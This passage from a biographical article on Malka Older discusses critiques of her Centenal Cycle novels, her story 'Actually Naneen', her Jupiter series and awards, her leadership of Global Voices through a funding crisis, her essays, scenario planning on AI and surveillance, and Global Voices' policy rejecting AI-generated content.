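Reviewers have raised practical objections. Mal Warwick on Books calls the system a "non-starter" as a remedy for present-day politics, because each unit of 100,000 people would have to arrange its own defence, foreign policy and trade. This is a fair point about the many governments that hold only one or two centenals, but it overlooks the large ones, which hold thousands and could share the costs among them. Lawyers, Guns & Money asks how goods could move if the law changed at every traffic light, and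 how a government could promise services when the next election might take away half its taxpayers. Common trade rules would answer the first question, but somebody would have to make them, and the Supermajority's powers are vague. I don't see an answer to the second question in the system as Older describes it.

In *State Tectonics*, opponents attack Information's monopoly on news by setting up rival channels. Characters old enough to remember the world before Information recall how competing sources destroyed any shared idea of truth, while younger ones think a single source is too easy to misuse. The question goes on the ballot in loaded wording, and voters end the monopoly by a landslide. The reviewer at Lawyers, Guns & Money finds the winning side's case naive, because rich people and companies would be the first to exploit an open market in news. The case does have that gap, which leaves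 Older's second frustration of 2012 without a solution. But she had told Peper that she was not trying to invent a utopia, and that democracy also needs a commitment to human rights, however well the voting works.

### The novel as a simulation

Older returned to *Infomocracy* in "Imagined Systems", a 2021 academic chapter written with Zachary Pirtle, who has also written about involving the public in decisions at NASA. They think science fiction is more useful for working out what sort of world people want than for predicting the future, which they doubt it does well. In their view, a novel like *Infomocracy* can serve as a simulation for testing the values behind policies, the rules for how people govern themselves and their technology.

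Unlike a computer model, which follows its rules even when its maker dislikes the result, a novel can end however the novelist chooses, so *Infomocracy* cannot show whether micro-democracy would work. It can show what the system would require of people, which is easy to miss in an outline. Mandergerrying, for example, follows from two attractive rules, free choice of government and free movement.

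### "Actually Naneen"

Slate published the short story *Actually Naneen* in December 2019, and Issues in Science and Technology republished it in February 2025. It is about a family and has no elections in it. Shristi sits in a playground with two friends, Karen and Blaise, and tells them that she will probably have to replace Naneen, the robot nanny who is minding her two daughters. Naneen looked after Shristi when she was a child, and then her brother. The family later put the robot into storage, and when Shristi's first daughter was born, Shristi's father adapted newer software to run on it.

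Naneen is wearing out. The snack drawer is stuck because the chassis has warped, and instructions sometimes need repeating. Naneen also mixes the girls up with Shristi. The repairers say that replacing so many parts would change the nanny's personality, and the repairs would cost nearly as much as a new nanny. Blaise, whose own nanny can fly short distances, tells Shristi to remember that Naneen is a machine, and asks whether she would keep a driver that could no longer do its job.

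Shristi says the children will miss Naneen, but one of them has already asked for a nanny with built-in juice dispensers. Blaise suggests the change may be harder on the parents. At home, Shristi thinks of asking Naneen how to prepare the girls for the replacement, but it feels cruel, even though she believes Naneen has no feelings. She asks for a hug instead. Naneen warms up more slowly than it used to, but still knows exactly how tightly Shristi liked to be held as a child.

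The story stops there, before Shristi has decided anything. Her attachment is real whatever Naneen is, but it is hard to tell whether she is attached to the machine or to her own childhood, which nobody else has recorded in such detail. An early detail makes the second reading more likely, since Naneen's system tells parents from children by physical signs such as age and hormones, not by who they are. If Shristi is right that Naneen feels nothing, she cannot hurt it by replacing it, yet Blaise's comparison with a driver still sounds wrong to her. Near the end of the playground scene, she briefly imagines robot friends on the bench who would take all their cues from her and have no problems of their own. They would be rather empty company, although the same quality makes Naneen's hug perfect.

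### Jupiter, protest and other later work

Older wrote three episodes of the shared fantasy serial *Born to the Blade* in 2018 and published a story collection, *...And Other Disasters*, in 2019. According to a later author note on Reactor's 2016 essay *Living in an Infomocracy*, she was also lead writer for a licensed sequel to the television series *Orphan Black* and created *Ninth Step Station*, which was running on the fiction service Serial Box in 2019.

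Her second series is lighter. Mossa, a detective like Sherlock Holmes, and Pleiti, a scholar, investigate crimes on Jupiter, where people live because their ancestors ruined the Earth. The books are *The Mimicking of Known Successes* (2023), *The Imposition of Unnecessary Obstacles* (2024) and *The Potency of Ungovernable Impulses* (2025). People on Jupiter have long disagreed about whether to return to Earth. The Classicists want to go back, while the Modernists think that people should adapt to the home they have. Tsunami survivors in Japan faced a similar choice about their ruined towns.

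Secession comes up again in the second book. Seventeen people have disappeared from a university, and some of them turn out to have built their own settlement, where they live mostly apart from the rest of Jupiter's population. Older favoured letting such people go in 2017, but in this book the detectives look at what they left behind.

Older edited *We Will Rise Again* (2025) with the novelists Karen Lord and Annalee Newitz. The anthology collects stories and essays on protest, resistance and hope.

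### Awards

Older's novels have often been finalists for the main science fiction prizes, and some accounts mistakenly report a nomination as a win. *State Tectonics* was one of four runners-up for the 2019 Prometheus Award, which the Libertarian Futurist Society (2019) gives to fiction about freedom. Travis Corcoran's *Causes of Separation* won, as Locus' *2019 Prometheus Awards Winners* (2019) also reports. *Infomocracy* was a finalist for the Neukom Institute's debut prize the same year and lost to *The Book of M*, according to Locus' *2019 Neukom Awards Winners* (2019).

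The Centenal Cycle was a finalist for the 2019 Hugo Award for Best Series, according to The Hugo Awards' *2019 Hugo Awards*. Uncanny Magazine's note on Older gives the year as 2018, perhaps because the last book came out that year. The university profile lists *The Mimicking of Known Successes* as a finalist for the Nebula, Hugo, Locus and Ignyte awards for best novella. Its sequel was a finalist for the 2025 Locus Award for best science fiction novel.

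The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists only "Worldcon" under further honours. Worldcon is the World Science Fiction Convention, whose members vote on the Hugos. The convention is not itself a prize, and it is unclear from the entry whether the word refers to a guest of honour invitation or something else.

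## Leading Global Voices and writing on technology and institutions

Older has run Global Voices since September 2024. It publishes news and commentary by people who live in the places they write about, and volunteers translate it. Global Voices is much smaller than the fictional organisation in her first trilogy, which alone supplies the whole world with checked information, and it takes a different approach.

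Ethan Zuckerman and Rebecca MacKinnon founded Global Voices in 2004, when both were fellows at a Harvard centre that studies the internet. MacKinnon had run CNN's bureau in Beijing. Zuckerman had spent five years travelling between Massachusetts and West Africa. In *#KeepGVStrong*, Zuckerman (2025) recalled that the Africa in American news looked almost nothing like the one he kept visiting. Local bloggers were already describing these places better, so the two began linking to their blogs.

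### How Global Voices works

The organisation still reports on what people are saying in their own countries, but it now also edits original stories. Lyndersay describes its three long-running programmes in *Georgia's 16 years managing Global Voices*. Lingua's volunteers translate stories for more than 20 sister sites, the largest of which are the Spanish and Malagasy sites. Advox defends free speech online. Rising Voices trains people from under-represented communities to tell their own stories, often in indigenous languages. In *Rising Voices listening to the world on its own terms*, Zuckerman (2024) gives the example of Abisag Aguilar, a trainee teacher in Mexico who makes TikTok videos in Yucatec Maya about traditional sweets and medicines.

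Most contributors are unpaid. Georgia Popplewell, managing director until 2025, told Lyndersay that translators who choose their own stories work as volunteers, while "if we ask you to do something, we probably pay you". A small staff edits and coordinates the work.

Global Voices is legally a Dutch nonprofit. According to Global Voices' *Board*, its founders, volunteers and contractors are all represented on the board. The contractors' representative, Gabriela García Calderón, has translated more than 12,000 stories into Spanish, and a volunteers' representative has served as co-chair. Some of the people whose work the executive director oversees therefore help choose who holds that post. This protects the community from a leader who ignores it, but it could make budget cuts awkward, since a board member may have to vote on colleagues' pay.

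### The appointment

Ivan Sigal announced in February 2024 that he would step down after 16 years as executive director of Global Voices. The board searched worldwide for six months, and the organisation announced Older's appointment on 15 September. Mary Kay Magistad, the board chair, said Older had impressed the board with her respect for the organisation's values and her ideas about what it could do. Sigal had been reading Older's novels since 2018 and, in *Celebrating Malka Older's arrival at Global Voices*, called it "uncanny" how closely they matched his daily conversations with colleagues.

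The announcement focuses on Older's fiction, research and aid work and does not mention any experience of running a newsroom or raising money. Fundraising experience mattered within a year, though Older had dealt with donors in her posts at Mercy Corps.

Older first knew Global Voices as a reader. In *A message from Malka Older, Global Voices' new Executive Director*, she explained that she liked finding news about food, music and local disputes alongside the geopolitics. Later she looked for a real organisation to direct readers of her novels to, and Global Voices worked on nearly everything she wrote about. As a sociologist of organisations, she was also fascinated by what she called its "ongoing experiment in virtual governance".

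Older told the board that transparent, ethical information from many perspectives is "one of the most critical levers" for improving democracy, equity and empathy. Her author profile at Global Voices adds "decentralized" and "accessible" to the list, with a joke that she believed in this strongly enough to write three thrillers about it. The thrillers also contain the best objection, since most voters in them never look up what Information offers them. Publishing a good story from Madagascar helps only if somebody outside Madagascar wants to read it, and Global Voices has less control over that than over what it publishes.

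In her message, Older also describes how she thinks institutions should work. She thinks Global Voices does good work partly because it listens, decentralises decisions and pays attention to the process as well as the outcome. She most emphasises that people enjoy belonging to the group. This plausibly matters for an organisation that depends on volunteers, who can leave whenever they like. It is less clear that the same habits help when money runs short and somebody has to decide quickly what to stop doing.

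### Kathmandu and a change of managers

Older's first summit, the organisation's ninth, took place in Kathmandu on 6 and 7 December 2024, less than three months after she started the job. Nepali Times, in *Global Voices Summit in Kathmandu* (2024), expected more than 300 people from 40 countries. Zuckerman counted about a hundred, but he probably meant the contributors who had been meeting privately since the start of the week, before the public sessions. The programme covered free expression, language diversity and governments that pursue their critics abroad, according to Global Voices' *About the Summit*.

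Global Voices' *Exploring Wikimedia Collaboration on Language Preservation* (2025) reports that volunteers from Wikipedia and its sister projects joined the private meetings and a Rising Voices gathering, and came away with new ideas for working together to preserve languages. Wikipedia needs people who can write in small languages and can give them the publishing outlet they need.

Later that month Global Voices advertised for a managing director to work with Older. Popplewell had held the post since 2008. She told Lyndersay that she and Sigal had agreed to hand over after a certain number of years, so her departure was not a reaction to the new director or to the funding crisis that followed. Her term ended in March 2025, though she stayed on while the search continued. By July, Eddie Avila, who had led Rising Voices, was co-managing director. Zuckerman names Krittika Vishwanath as the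 third director alongside Older and Avila, so she presumably shares the managing director post with Avila. Popplewell has gone back to volunteering and sets the weekly news quiz.

### The funding crisis

Global Voices had relied mainly on grants from foundations such as MacArthur, Ford and Knight. After the Trump administration cut international aid in 2025, some of the organisation's partners, including the Open Technology Fund, had their own funding held up and could not pass any on. Thousands of other organisations that had lost government funding also turned to the same few foundations. Zuckerman wrote that Global Voices had been through hard times before but had "never seen anything like" this.

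On 10 July 2025 Global Voices appealed to readers for $250,000 to keep its news and translation sites running. It has no office, so most of its money goes on staff. Many funders prefer to pay for activities and will cover only a small share of salaries, which makes little sense for an organisation whose activities consist of people writing, editing and translating. Readership was rising, but this brought in no money because Global Voices refuses to run advertisements or charge for access.

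The appeal suggested that a dollar for each visit to the site would be enough, or five dollars from one visit in five. That was optimistic, since few free websites persuade close to a fifth of their visitors to pay. By 3 November, Global Voices had received 250 individual donations and $18,000 in anonymous gifts. The gifts covered about 7 per cent of the target, so the 250 donations would have had to average $928 to supply the rest. Global Voices then asked 30 contributors to write about the story they were proudest of, hoping that readers would match the money already given. It does not seem to have published a final total.

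Global Voices was still short of money in April 2026, when it asked for donations towards a series on local responses to the climate crisis and said it had more stories than it could afford to publish. The first extra goal was $1,000, to pay for one more column analysing how the media frame events.

Global Voices has nevertheless kept operating. Advox was publishing regularly in October 2026, including a report, based on 1,819 posts, about Brazilian far-right users who tried to manipulate Grok, X's chatbot, while spreading a hoax about President Lula. Older is still executive director. PublicSpaces, a Dutch conference about the internet and public values, lists her by that title among its 2026 speakers, and Global Voices has announced no successor.

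### Preparing for disasters that rich countries expect to survive

Older has also published opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Nation and Foreign Policy, according to her university profile. The Times essay, "What We Believe About Our Institutions", appeared in 2021. In another essay, she returns to the subject of her 2018 Carnegie Council podcast, how poorly prepared some rich countries are for disasters.

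Older uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a new example in *Disasters*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. She argues that closing borders, requiring masks and shutting businesses when necessary was proving cheaper, easier and safer than caring for everyone who fell ill in a nearly unchecked epidemic. Many wealthy countries had still chosen the latter, which she attributes partly to hubris, a belief that they can deal with whatever comes. "We can't", she writes, and she hopes that admitting this would free more resources for the environmental catastrophe already happening.

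The comparison of costs leaves out that closures also deprive children of schooling and workers of wages, and that the people who lose most from them are not always the people they protect. An island can also shut its borders far more easily than Belgium can.

Hubris is also only one possible explanation, as Older acknowledges with the words "in part". A government may fully understand a danger and still spend too little on preparing for it, because voters notice a new hospital more than a flood that did no damage. More humility would not change that, but Older's academic proposal for public standards by which voters could judge a disaster response would help, because it would give a government a political reason to prepare before a flood.

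### Speculative resistance

A second argument concerns the political use of fiction. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, credits Older with the term "speculative resistance", which means challenging the present order by describing radically different alternatives. People who have seen only one arrangement tend to treat it as the only one available. A detailed alternative can weaken that assumption even if it isn't a good plan. Micro-democracy, for example, is useful even to readers who reject it if they have had to think about why a country's territory needs to be in one piece.

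The magazine's essay gives some evidence that stories can have this effect, though the example is not Older's. American police dramas have led people in other countries to demand a lawyer and a phone call when arrested, and some police have agreed even where no law required it. Older had described the same mechanism to Harvard Magazine when explaining narrative disorder.

The mechanism works equally well for bad ideas. Viewers of the same dramas can also come to believe that a suspect who asks for a lawyer is guilty. Stories also tend to spread because they are exciting, so speculative resistance needs more than radical alternatives. Writers have to make the better alternatives as entertaining as the worse ones, which may be why Older puts hers in thrillers.

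### Scenarios for AI and surveillance

Older's main published work on AI is "The Art of Strategic Conversation: Surveillance, AI, and the IMAJINE Scenarios", published in the journal Surveillance & Society in 2023. She wrote it with Matthew Finch, who works on scenario planning; Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher known for work on privacy; and Annina Lux of the consultancy Capgemini Invent. IMAJINE was a European research project on inequality between regions, and its scenarios describe several futures for Europe. In his notice of the article, *An app is not going to solve our democracy* (Mechanical Dolphin, 2023), Finch says the four discuss how such futures can inform debate and decisions about AI and surveillance.

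A scenario exercise starts with a decision. The group picks out the factors that matter most to the decision and that nobody can predict, and combines them into a few contrasting futures. It then considers how each option would turn out in each future. Unlike forecasters, the group does not estimate which future is most likely.

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract for street cameras with software that flags suspicious behaviour. The council is unsure who will end up controlling the recordings and whether residents will accept being watched.

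| Who controls the recordings | How residents react | What the council may regret |
|---|---|---|
| The city | Most accept the cameras | The police keep finding new uses for them |
| The city | Many avoid or trick them | The software flags the wrong people |
| The supplier | Most accept the cameras | The price rises and the city cannot take its records elsewhere |
| The supplier | Many avoid or trick them | Nobody at the council can explain a false alarm |

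A right to leave the contract early and have the recordings deleted would help somewhat in all four cases, so the council can insist on it now without knowing which of them will happen. A single forecast, even a good one, would have given the council less reason to look for such a clause.

Caroline Baylon, who works on technology and future generations, also drew themes from the IMAJINE scenarios. Those listed in Mechanical Dolphin's *IMAJINE* (2022) include citizens who game automated policy systems, companies that take over from governments, and legal rights for intelligent software.

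The method's obvious weakness is that whoever chooses the uncertainties also decides what the group will discuss. The table above, for example, omits the question of whether the city needs cameras at all. It is also hard to show that scenarios lead to better decisions, because a scenario that makes no prediction cannot turn out to be wrong. These are good reasons to include people who will bring up what the planners forgot. Finch introduces Older as a science fiction writer and aid worker, and both jobs are relevant. Her trilogy had already depicted daily life under near-total recording, and she treats scenarios as a kind of story in her courses on predictive fictions. Older is one of the article's four authors, so its conclusions are not evidence of what she alone thinks.

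The same four wrote a shorter companion piece for the blog Blink. The piece is about how events that have not happened yet can help people understand surveillance, according to Mechanical Dolphin's *Blink and You'll Miss It* (2023). Older and Finch used scenarios again in a 2024 paper on climate action, written with Marie Mahon and others.

### AI at Global Voices

Older has said little in public about AI in her own name, and less about its risks. Her 2019 interview on The Open Mind, partly republished in The American Prospect (2019), was about high-tech dystopia more generally. When she joined Global Voices, she spoke only of "new challenges and opportunities" in a fast-changing media environment. Her story "Actually Naneen", about a robot nanny, deals with attachment to a machine, not danger from it.

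Global Voices adopted a policy on AI in March 2025, six months after Older took over. The policy is unsigned, so it may not match what she would have written herself. Contributors may use spelling checkers and look up words in an online translator, but Global Voices will not accept writing, translations or illustrations that a program has generated.

It gives two main reasons. The first is trust, because language models can produce false statements and a news organisation has to be accurate. The second is that models favour whatever is most common in the texts they learned from, which pushes writing towards the standard view in the standard language. Global Voices exists to publish the people this would leave out. It also objects to the environmental cost, the use of authors' work without permission and the poor conditions of many workers who help train the models.

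The first reason becomes weaker as models become more accurate, and editors can check facts whoever wrote the draft. The second will last longer, because a machine translation can get every fact right and still make a writer from Antananarivo sound like everyone else. But the ban has a drawback, which the policy acknowledges. Automatic tools are most useful to people writing in a second or third language, and Global Voices has many such writers.

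Other people at the organisation have gone further than Older. In 2024, Sigal praised human translation as a way of discovering other cultures, despite the ease of machine translation. Zuckerman worries that AI systems will absorb individual voices into one generic voice of authority that credits nobody. MacKinnon made AI the theme of her 2026 fundraising appeal. Pledge's *Fight AI slop with Rebecca's Global Voices 2026 fundraiser* calls Global Voices "a human antidote" to synthetic media and warns that people who are already invisible online will become more so in a world dominated by AI.

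That promise is hard to guarantee because, according to the policy, no existing tool can reliably detect generated text. Editors instead look for telltale signs and can ask for a rewrite or remove an article. A shorter notice on the Global Voices site rules out work made "entirely or mainly" with generative AI. A volunteer who rewrites two-thirds of a machine draft might reasonably think this is allowed, and an editor in another country would have little way of knowing how the article began.
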